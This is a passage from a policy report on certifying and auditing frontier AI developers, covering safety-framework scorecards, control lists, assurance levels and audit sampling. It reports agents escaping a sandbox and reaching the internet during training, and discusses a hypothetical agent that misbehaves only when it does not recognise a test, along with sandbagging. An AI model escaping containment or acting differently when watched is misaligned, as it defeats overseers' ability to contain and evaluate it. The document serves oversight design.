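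Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best promise any developer had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
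|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis (how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it) | 17% | 39% |

These figures measure written promises, so a company that broke its word could score well, and a careful company would score badly if its framework were terse. The benchmark is also SaferAI's own ideal, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Scores also depend on what the assessor chooses to count. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it also counted evidence outside the frameworks, such as published safety research.

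For a control list, the pattern across the four areas matters more than the ranking. A developer could score high on governance by combining measures, most of which some company already has or has promised: G42 has a management risk committee, OpenAI has an advisory group that reviews test results, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. A scheme owner could require all of these today, and a developer could hardly call them impractical when a competitor has already promised them. Companies offer much less to copy on deciding how much risk is acceptable, where every company scored below 25%. Nearly all scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. The top score for safeguards against loss of control was 30%.

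### Lists that a scheme owner could borrow

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is the easiest to adopt because accredited auditors already certify companies against it. A company must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The standard's annex has 38 reference controls.

In January 2025, Anthropic announced an accredited certificate issued by Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs. Amazon and Microsoft have certificates for particular products, including Bedrock and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Google has one for its cloud business. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as informed by the standard, which is not a claim to be certified. These certificates confirm that a company has an orderly way of managing AI within the stated scope, but the standard sets no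 limit on a model's capability and no minimum strength for a filter.

The AI Controls Matrix, from an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, is more technical. Its first edition, from July 2025, had 243 controls in 18 domains. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives auditors instructions for each control. For example, the procedure for checking secure development, which an auditor could already use on a frontier developer, is to obtain a full inventory of models, compare it with training logs to see whether anything is missing, and examine a sample.

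Other entries leave nearly everything to judgement. The control on agents requires only that security boundaries be established for them. Under the guidelines, the auditor examines the model's refusals and documentation but has no figure for how often an agent may cross a boundary. The matrix also grew out of cloud security, so its threat categories cover problems such as poisoned data and stolen models, with little on what a model that works as intended might help someone do.

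*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, gives the most specific list for one problem, the theft of model weights. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 criminal syndicates and rogue insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority operations. The levels give a scheme owner a clear way to match security to the value of the weights. An auditor can check the recommended measures and hire testers to imitate the weaker attackers, but can't easily imitate a determined intelligence agency. Because the levels cover only theft, a developer could meet level 5 and still sell access to anyone.

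The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the broadest. Signatories commit to identify and analyse four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), define measurable risk tiers, say which attackers their security should stop, and report on each model before release. They must also report serious incidents by set deadlines, for example within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The chapter also has rules on outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused. But each developer sets its own risk tiers and decides how much remaining risk to accept. Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks weakest on these subjects.

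| List | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organised way to manage AI | Limits on capability, strength of safeguards |
| AI Controls Matrix | Security and testing procedures over a model's life | Most pass marks, dangerous capabilities |
| RAND levels | Protection of weights against named attackers | Every risk except theft |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Risk tiers, safeguards, model reports, incident reports | Where the tiers lie, how much risk is acceptable |

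A scheme owner could take governance from ISO/IEC 42001, audit procedures from the matrix, weight security from RAND, and the risk domains and reporting deadlines from the Code. An auditor using the combined list would still not know how good a biological filter has to be.

### Auditing a developer against its own framework

One option is to audit each developer against its own safety framework. The developer wrote the framework for its own models and has publicly accepted it, so an audit could start immediately. It would also catch plain breaches. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised.

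The auditor must first determine which of the developer's documents applies. OpenAI has both a Preparedness Framework and a governance framework it wrote for Californian and European law. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework. If the developer made the choice, it could pick the document that is easier to satisfy.

The Anthropic policy in force until February 2026 provided for an outside review, about once a year, of procedural compliance but not substantive outcomes. A reviewer could have confirmed that the right executives had received and approved a safety report without having to decide whether its safeguards were good enough.

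Anthropic then rewrote the policy. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic no longer promised to stop if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It argued that pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace. That may be right, but the change affects what an audit can establish. An auditor who found in January that Anthropic had trained a model without adequate safeguards could have recorded a breach, but the same conduct might have complied in March. A certificate stating only that Anthropic "follows its policy" would have had the same wording in both months.

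Other companies have also changed their criteria. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework and listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research categories, meaning subjects for study that didn't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. An auditor who relied on that version would have had few thresholds for judging the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. The next month OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

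Penalties for violating a framework could lead developers to write vaguer ones. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. A lawyer protecting the company would replace "will" with "may" wherever possible. An audit against the developer's framework is therefore a useful minimum if the certificate names the framework's version and the auditor reports every commitment the developer has weakened since the last audit.

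### Prescribing the controls

The scheme owner could instead write requirements for everyone that are as specific as OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would keep transcripts of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, and have monitors that can pause a training run before harm occurs. An auditor could check each of these in a few days by trying to edit an old transcript, reading the grader's inputs and staging a false alarm.

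Specific rules also stop a developer from lowering its costs by writing itself an easier policy.

The scheme owner may prescribe the wrong controls. A list written in June 2026 would almost certainly have required a sandbox, an isolated environment in which to run agents during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in additional layers, and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. A developer that had just passed an audit against the June list could have cited its certificate as a reason not to add these measures.

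A fixed list also encourages companies to spend on what the auditor checks. This does little harm when a control is clearly useful and easy to verify, like the unalterable transcripts, but more when passing depends on a set of sample attacks, because a developer can train its filter to block those specific attacks. A fixed list therefore suits controls that provide most of their value just by being in place, and is riskier for controls that have to withstand attackers.

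### Setting outcomes and leaving methods to verifiers

If rules about methods become outdated, a government could instead set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most effective methods. A regulator whose clients caused too much harm would lose its licence.

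Private regulation is attractive because officials don't have to know how to secure a data centre or train a filter. A private regulator can hire people who do, change its rules within weeks, and try a method that a rival hasn't thought of. Unlike a single official list, several approaches running side by side would also produce evidence about which works best.

Judging regulators by outcomes works well where harm is frequent enough to count. A government could set a maximum number of crashes per million miles for driverless cars and see within a year which regulators were meeting it. But frontier AI's worst outcomes are rare or have never happened. Suppose the target is less than a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe per developer per year. If ten developers go five years without one, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3/50, or 6% per developer per year. That is sixty times the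 target, so the government could hardly use the clean record to tell an excellent regulator from a reckless one.

The government would have to use substitutes for the real outcome, such as a filter's failure rate or how long staff take to notice a rogue agent. Those are better targets than a count of catastrophes, but someone has to decide which substitutes matter and what score is good enough, which brings back most of the original disagreement. The proposal also depends heavily on how the government licenses and disciplines the regulators, because developers would prefer a lenient one. Outcome targets make the most sense for the parts of the list that an auditor can measure often, with licensed verifiers free to choose the tests.

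### Requiring a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but they also call for a rethink of how AI researchers have adapted them. Under this approach, the developer can choose any controls but must persuade a reviewer that they are sufficient.

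Suppose a developer wants to start a training run and claims that its agents are very unlikely to damage outside systems. It might argue that the agents can't reach the internet, that monitors would detect an escape, and that staff could then stop the run in time. It would supply evidence for each step, such as the results of escape attempts, and the reviewer could challenge any of them. If testing shows that containment fails in 1% of trials and that monitors miss 5% of escapes, the developer might multiply the two and claim a risk of 0.05%. That is valid only if the failures are independent. An agent capable of escaping may also be capable of avoiding detection. In the worst case, monitors miss every escape and the risk is 1%, twenty times higher than claimed. A checklist that assessed containment and monitoring separately would not reveal this mistake.

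In its September guidelines, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that the complexity of AI makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi outlines the organisational side of the proposal. Before training, staff would record dissenting views and imagine how the run could go wrong, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would each have to approve the run. The documents would list the remaining risks and how staff should respond as incidents become more severe. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage. By 18 November, OpenAI counted safety cases among its new processes and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release.

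This is a serious proposal, and the written dissents would be especially useful to an auditor, who could see which objections managers overruled. But it has gaps that matter for certification. The approvers are all OpenAI executives, and thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, though he thinks full adoption would be a great improvement. He also doubts that the whole list would be a sufficient case for much more advanced systems. An outside reviewer would need a figure for acceptable risk, or at least a description of it, and developers have hardly begun to supply one.

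Complacency can also make a safety case fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A frontier developer whose earlier models had caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption. A safety case is therefore best used for risks that no standard control covers, and only when the reviewer has the time and expertise to look for flaws in it.

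### Whether to publish early or wait

More research would improve all of these approaches, which is an argument for waiting. Weak early rules are hard to replace because developers build products around them, auditors train staff in them, and companies that comply have a reason to resist improvements. Speaking more generally, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, told 80,000 Hours that his main concern was that society would lock itself into an arrangement that works badly.

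Ball also described the harm of having no standard. In June 2026, he complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. He was working at OpenAI by then but wrote in a personal capacity. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Ball thought officials didn't know what would satisfy them, so they would keep refusing. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, so every week of delay is expensive.

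His two worries are compatible. In the same essay he warned that a standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September, and argued that nobody can work out good safeguards without experience of real use at scale. This is a good argument against making the list permanent, but also against waiting for a perfect one. OpenAI decided in August to revise its own framework, which supports his estimate of how quickly standards become outdated.

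Karnofsky (2024) reached a similar view earlier in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He points out that nuclear regulators assess a limited set of accidents, while AI could cause many kinds of harm through systems that don't exist yet. Mature risk management could take decades, so he wants companies to develop their safety commitments as they develop software, by releasing a rough version, noticing what goes wrong and revising it. He would judge a company less on the rigour of its first attempt than on how often it revises and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, one of the companies his approach would allow to proceed.

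The main difficulty with his proposal is that revision can also make a standard weaker, and a developer that relaxed its framework every three months would still do well on frequency. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without clear justification. They noted that outsiders can't easily tell honest adaptation from backsliding when a company publishes no record of its changes.

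Commercial pressure strengthens the case for an early common list. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, and A News reports that it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for shared standards. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national requirements and prefers useful action to perfect policy. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

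On balance, the scheme owner should publish a control list early, because officials and customers are already making decisions without one. But the owner needs rules that make the list harder to weaken than to strengthen.

### How a versioned list could work

A versioned list separates minimum controls, which experts broadly accept, from provisional controls, which are still on trial. Every developer within scope would have to pass the minimum controls that apply to its risk profile. For each provisional control, a developer would either adopt it or explain in writing what it does instead, and would give the auditor its results in both cases. A developer would lose its certificate for refusing to report, but not for failing a provisional control.

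The payment card industry's data security standard has used a version of this. Its 2022 edition contained 51 new requirements that counted as best practice until 31 March 2025 and were mandatory afterwards, which gave companies time to prepare. However, the standard had already committed to making those requirements mandatory, whereas a frontier AI list would have to allow for a provisional control turning out to be useless.

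Each entry in the control list should state the risk the control addresses, what the developer must do, how an auditor tests the control, what counts as a pass, and when the scheme owner must review the entry. On the evidence so far, the minimum list could include a release committee, two-person approval for moving weights, records of agents' actions that cannot be altered, and incident reporting. Provisional controls might include a maximum failure rate for biological filters and a threshold for how often a model detects that it is being tested. For a severe risk with no adequate standard control, the developer would also submit a safety case.

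A workable rule might be to promote a provisional control once two developers have used it for six months, auditors from different firms reach the same verdict when they test it, and there is evidence that it reduces failures. That evidence could come from an experiment with the control switched on and off, or from an incident that the control would have prevented. A scheme owner also needs an emergency route for when a control has just failed and six months is too long to wait.

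Removing a control should be harder. The scheme owner would publish its reasons, the evidence and any dissenting votes, and would normally have to show that another control now works better. Expense alone would not justify removal. A control that reached its review date without a decision would stay in force. These rules would address the weakening that Stelling and colleagues found, while still letting the scheme owner drop a test that models have learned to recognise.

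OpenAI's incidents show how the process might have run in 2026. Suppose version 1.0, issued in June, required a sandbox for agents in training and testing and listed complete disconnection from the internet as provisional. After the July breach, the scheme owner could have used its emergency route to make disconnection mandatory in version 1.1. In September, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. An auditor who only read the network settings might have missed that gap. Version 1.2 could therefore have kept the requirement but changed the test, so that a developer passed only if its most capable models tried and failed to reach the internet. OpenAI says it now tests its systems continuously in this way.

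Incident reports can guide revisions only if companies count incidents the same way. OpenAI has proposed common severity levels and reporting thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. thezvi would also count attempts that a safeguard stopped. He is right for a control list, because blocked attempts are more common than successful ones and show which safeguards work. Companies also need to count them to calculate a failure rate. Ten escapes are much worse if monitors stopped no other attempts than if they stopped ninety.

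The standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, might take on some of this work. 李 reports that its functions would include rules for reporting incidents and defining how companies fulfil their voluntary commitments. The founders hadn't settled whether it would test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside its first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to newcomers. The founders could, for instance, promote controls that they already have and a smaller rival can't afford. Giving outsiders a majority of the votes on promoting and removing controls would reduce that risk.

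Developers would also have a reason to hide incidents if each report led to a new requirement. The scheme owner could partly offset this by treating a prompt report as evidence that monitoring works, and by withdrawing the certificate of any developer that concealed a serious incident. It could also publish the lesson from an incident without naming the developer. Auditors would still have to compare the reports with the developer's logs, since a developer may report no incidents because its controls are excellent or because it isn't looking for any.

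## Moving from self-assessment to third-party audit

Once a scheme has a list of controls, someone has to check whether the developer follows it. Asking the developer is cheap, while letting outsiders permanently monitor its systems is expensive and exposes its secrets. Most schemes fall somewhere in between, so it helps to know how much assurance each extra step adds.

### What each step adds

Alder, the invented developer with private weights, has a rule that two named employees must approve every transfer of weights. At the lowest step, an executive signs a declaration that Alder follows the rule. The signature gives outsiders no evidence, but it has some value because a careful executive will ask the security team before signing, and a false statement may expose the company to a lawsuit.

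The next step is internal audit. Internal auditors may be employees or hired specialists, but they report to the board and not to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline to the 1930s and notes that it is now standard at listed companies and financial firms. Its main advantage is access. Alder's internal auditor could read any transfer log on any day, while an outsider would have to negotiate to see one.

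Internal auditors can check the model itself, the systems around it, or the decisions people make about it. Gomez and colleagues think findings about the model are the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a filter. Findings about governance last longest, since companies rarely change who has the power to stop a release. Gomez and colleagues give an average gap of about 110 days between major model releases, so a company could release three models between yearly audits.

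The weakness of internal audit is that the company still pays the auditors' salaries and sets their budget. Gomez and colleagues accept that independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founder. They favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. This would probably improve the audits, but ISO/IEC would still class them as first-party assessment.

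In an outside document review, someone whose career doesn't depend on Alder's managers reads the rule, the logs and the test reports and judges whether they support the company's claims. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include the largest developers, gives the example of a hacking exercise that turns out to measure skill at puzzles. A good reviewer can spot that flaw from the documents, but the Forum concedes that a document review can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. The reviewer also depends on Alder to provide the right documents.

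In outside testing, the auditor tries to move a file with only one approval to see whether the attempt succeeds. The auditor can also rerun the developer's tests. The Forum finds that this often reveals faulty scoring or results that change with small differences in wording. Or the auditor can design new tests, which are better for finding dangers the developer never thought of.

Even a good test covers only the day it is run, and Alder could change its transfer software the next morning. Continuous verification gives the auditor an automatic feed that raises an alert when the software changes or a transfer lacks an approval. But someone has to check that the feed is complete, and thieves might use it as a new route into Alder's systems.

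The lower steps are still needed once the higher ones are in place. An outside auditor with six weeks at Alder will waste time on obvious problems if nobody inside has already found them.

### How existing schemes arrange the steps

Britain's Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that began in 2014, has two levels that require the same five controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access control and malware protection. For the basic certificate, the company fills in a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also scans the company's systems for weaknesses and tests a sample of its devices. The Plus certificate is therefore better evidence of the same level of security.

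In CMMC, the American scheme for defence contractors, both the number of requirements and the type of assessor change with the level. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and contractors may assess themselves for some contracts but must hire an authorised outside firm for most. Either way, the Level 2 assessment is due every three years, and a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. Level 3 has the most requirements, and government assessors check them.

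The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme, launched in October 2025, also has two levels. At Level 1, a company publishes its own answers to a questionnaire based on the AI Controls Matrix. Level 2 adds ISO/IEC 42001 certification by an outside auditor and automated scoring of the questionnaire. This is a real improvement, but the auditor examines how the company manages AI and may not have tested each answer, such as those about protection against model theft.

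The Cyber Essentials arrangement is the clearest for frontier AI. A developer's risk profile should determine which controls it needs, and a separate grade should show how thoroughly someone checked them. If one number stands for both, as in CMMC, a buyer who sees "Level 2" can't tell from that alone whether an outside assessor checked the controls.

### What happened when contractors graded themselves

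The American government tried self-assessment first. Its contracts required companies that handled sensitive defence information to meet the 110 requirements by the end of 2017, and a company that accepted a contract in effect declared that it complied. In July 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that a group of contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some of the failings were basic, such as weak passwords and missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

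The department announced CMMC that year as a move away from self-attestation. While developing the scheme, it also made the self-declarations more precise by requiring contractors, from late 2020, to score themselves and file the result in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, and the lowest possible score is −203.

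A precise self-assessment score can still be wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company did not correct its reported score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. The Justice Department also sued the Georgia Institute of Technology, alleging that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. The university settled, so no court ruled on the claim.

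Both cases began with whistleblowers, without whom the government might have kept relying on the scores. The cases show that a signature, a published method and the threat of a fraud case did not reliably produce honest scores. Some contractors probably also misjudged themselves in good faith, which a penalty for lying does not fix. It is unclear how common such overstatement was, because lawsuits tend to involve the worst conduct and the inspector general looked at only a few companies.

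The first version of CMMC, in 2020, would have required every contractor to have an outside assessor. After complaints about cost, the government brought back self-assessment in 2021 for Level 1 and part of Level 2. This was reasonable for companies whose information is of little interest to foreign spies, but a frontier developer's weights would be of great interest to them.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

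Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how thoroughly a developer has been checked. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with filters on and off, plus a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, any concealment |
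| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, computing records, incident records, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, all relevant decisions and messages, constant automated monitoring | The auditor can see every major training run and found none that the company had hidden | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
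| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Hardware and cryptographic records show that the company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The biggest change from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is that the auditor no longer relies mostly on what the company says about itself, and instead bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered. Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions wouldn't call an AAL-1 assessment an audit. At AAL-2 the auditor also checks that the model under test is the one that customers use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs. This should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively lying.

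AAL-3 mostly drops that assumption, and AAL-4 drops it entirely. The paper borrows the idea for AAL-4 from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat, and suggests that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need AAL-4. Neither level is available yet. In January 2026 the paper projected that AAL-3 would be available in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

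For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that a leading company could be defined as one that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They estimate very roughly that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 or more and the top levels several million dollars a year.

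These recommendations seem right, but AAL-1 is a weak basis for certifying a whole company because it covers only one system and its conclusions expire quickly. A developer with a single model could reasonably start there. But at Alder, an AAL-1 audit of the public chatbot would provide almost no evidence about the thousands of agents that change the company's code.

An assurance level measures confidence in an audit's conclusions, not the safety of the developer's systems. For example, an auditor could spend years at a developer and conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are bad.

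### Checking that a control worked all year

In SOC 2, accountants distinguish between a control's design and its operating effectiveness. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For a Type 2 report, the auditor normally samples evidence from the whole period.

The size of the sample limits what the auditor can claim. Suppose that a control fails in a proportion p of cases. The chance that one case picked at random is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n such cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants to know how large p could be before a completely clean sample becomes surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

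upper bound on failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact form of the 3/n shortcut.

| Clean cases, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

59 clean transfers support the claim that Alder's rule fails less than 5% of the time, while supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000. One bad transfer among the 59 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 7.8%, and the auditor would then need a total sample of 93, with no second failure, to bring it back under 5%.

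Whether 5% is good enough depends on the control. If Alder makes 2,000 transfers a year, a failure rate just under 5% means almost 100 transfers without proper approval, and one is enough for a theft. Even if the failure rate were 1%, a sample of 59 would contain no failures about 55% of the time. For a control like this, the auditor should have a program check all 2,000 entries and keep sampling for evidence that a person has to read, such as the reasons the approvers gave. The auditor also has to compare the log with network records to find transfers that were never logged, since no sample from the log would contain them.

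The first row of the table is a problem for controls that people rarely use. If Alder's release committee met before each of four launches and signed every time, the formula supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 53%. The auditor learns more by reading the four decisions closely to see what evidence the committee had and whether anyone objected. If an emergency shutdown has never happened, the only way to test it is a drill.

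### When clean samples mislead

The formula works only if the sampled cases are typical of the ones that matter. That is a fair assumption when honest staff sometimes forget a signature, but not when people are trying to defeat a control.

Suppose a filter blocks all 3,000 harmful requests in an auditor's collection. Even if its failure rate against attackers were only one in a thousand, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. When they find a wording that works, they can reuse and share it, and the filter's failure rate for that wording may be close to 100%.

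More samples from the same collection wouldn't help much. The auditor could more usefully report how much effort went into an attack, for instance that four specialists with full knowledge of the filter failed to beat it in three weeks. A reader can compare that with the attackers the developer is worried about. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, takes a similar approach. It commits developers to match the skill of likely misusers when they measure what a model can do, and to test their safeguards under attack, including attempts to retrain the model.

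The formula also fails if a model behaves differently when it is tested. Suppose that one of Alder's agents takes a forbidden action in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of tests. It will then misbehave in only 0.1% of tests. An auditor who runs 300 tests has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and would then correctly report a failure rate below 1% in tests, even though the rate in real tasks is 2%.

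Auditors can reduce this problem. At AAL-2, they would use access to a model's internals to look for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding what it can do. They can also sample records of real use, where there are fewer signs that the model is being tested. But the most serious opportunities for harm seldom appear in those records. For these risks, a certificate should describe what the auditor tried and omit any percentage that assumes failures are random.

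### What pushes developers towards outside checks

Developers have reasons to stay on the lower steps, which cost less and reveal less. Illinois has made the clearest legal push so far to move them higher. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill passed the state Senate 52–5 and then, in May 2026, the House 110–0. It has since become law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require them.

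The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it requires audits only of large developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies. The auditor must have experience of working with specialists in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

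The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Act also gives self-declarations some legal force, because it forbids a large developer from making materially false statements about how it follows its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

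However, the auditor checks the developer against its own framework, so a vague framework will be easy to comply with. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but hardly yet for frontier AI. The Act also sets no minimum length or assurance level for the audit. Cooley presents the law as a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. A thorough auditor could use it that way, but a hurried one might do little more than read documents.

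In the European Union, developers commit under the Code to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the most serious risks, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, sound information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. The developer must give them suitable access, which can include the model's internals and a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. Under the Code, 20 business days is considered enough for most evaluations, which is close to the length of AAL-1, but the evaluations can involve deeper access.

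Developers can skip the outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is similar to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, have no materially different way to cause harm, and show no other sign of increased risk. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

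Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators presume that signatories comply with the EU's AI Act, which reduces their paperwork and legal uncertainty. The incentive to sign grew on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission became able to request information, demand access to models or order recalls. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

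The White House Accord of September 2026 covers more of the steps than either law but is the least binding of the three. Its internal team, external auditor and board committee match the usual arrangement at a bank. The external auditor is supposed to assess whether controls operate as intended, so reviewing only their design wouldn't meet the commitment. But National Law Review notes that a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty, and that nobody has to publish an audit report.

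The timetable is also tight. The companies promised to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and, CNA reports, to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so unless an auditor started well before the deadline, the committees will at best have a few weeks of limited work to review. The accord suggests that its steps might later become law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that a new federal task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force was announced on 4 October, so its report is due around the beginning of February.

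Procurement may be the strongest incentive for third-party audit, because a company that fails the check loses the sale. CMMC works this way, and Britain has required Cyber Essentials for some central government contracts since 2014. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. This would reach developers that no audit law covers. It would have less effect on a developer that sells little to government, or on one whose model officials want enough to waive the requirement.

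### Too few auditors

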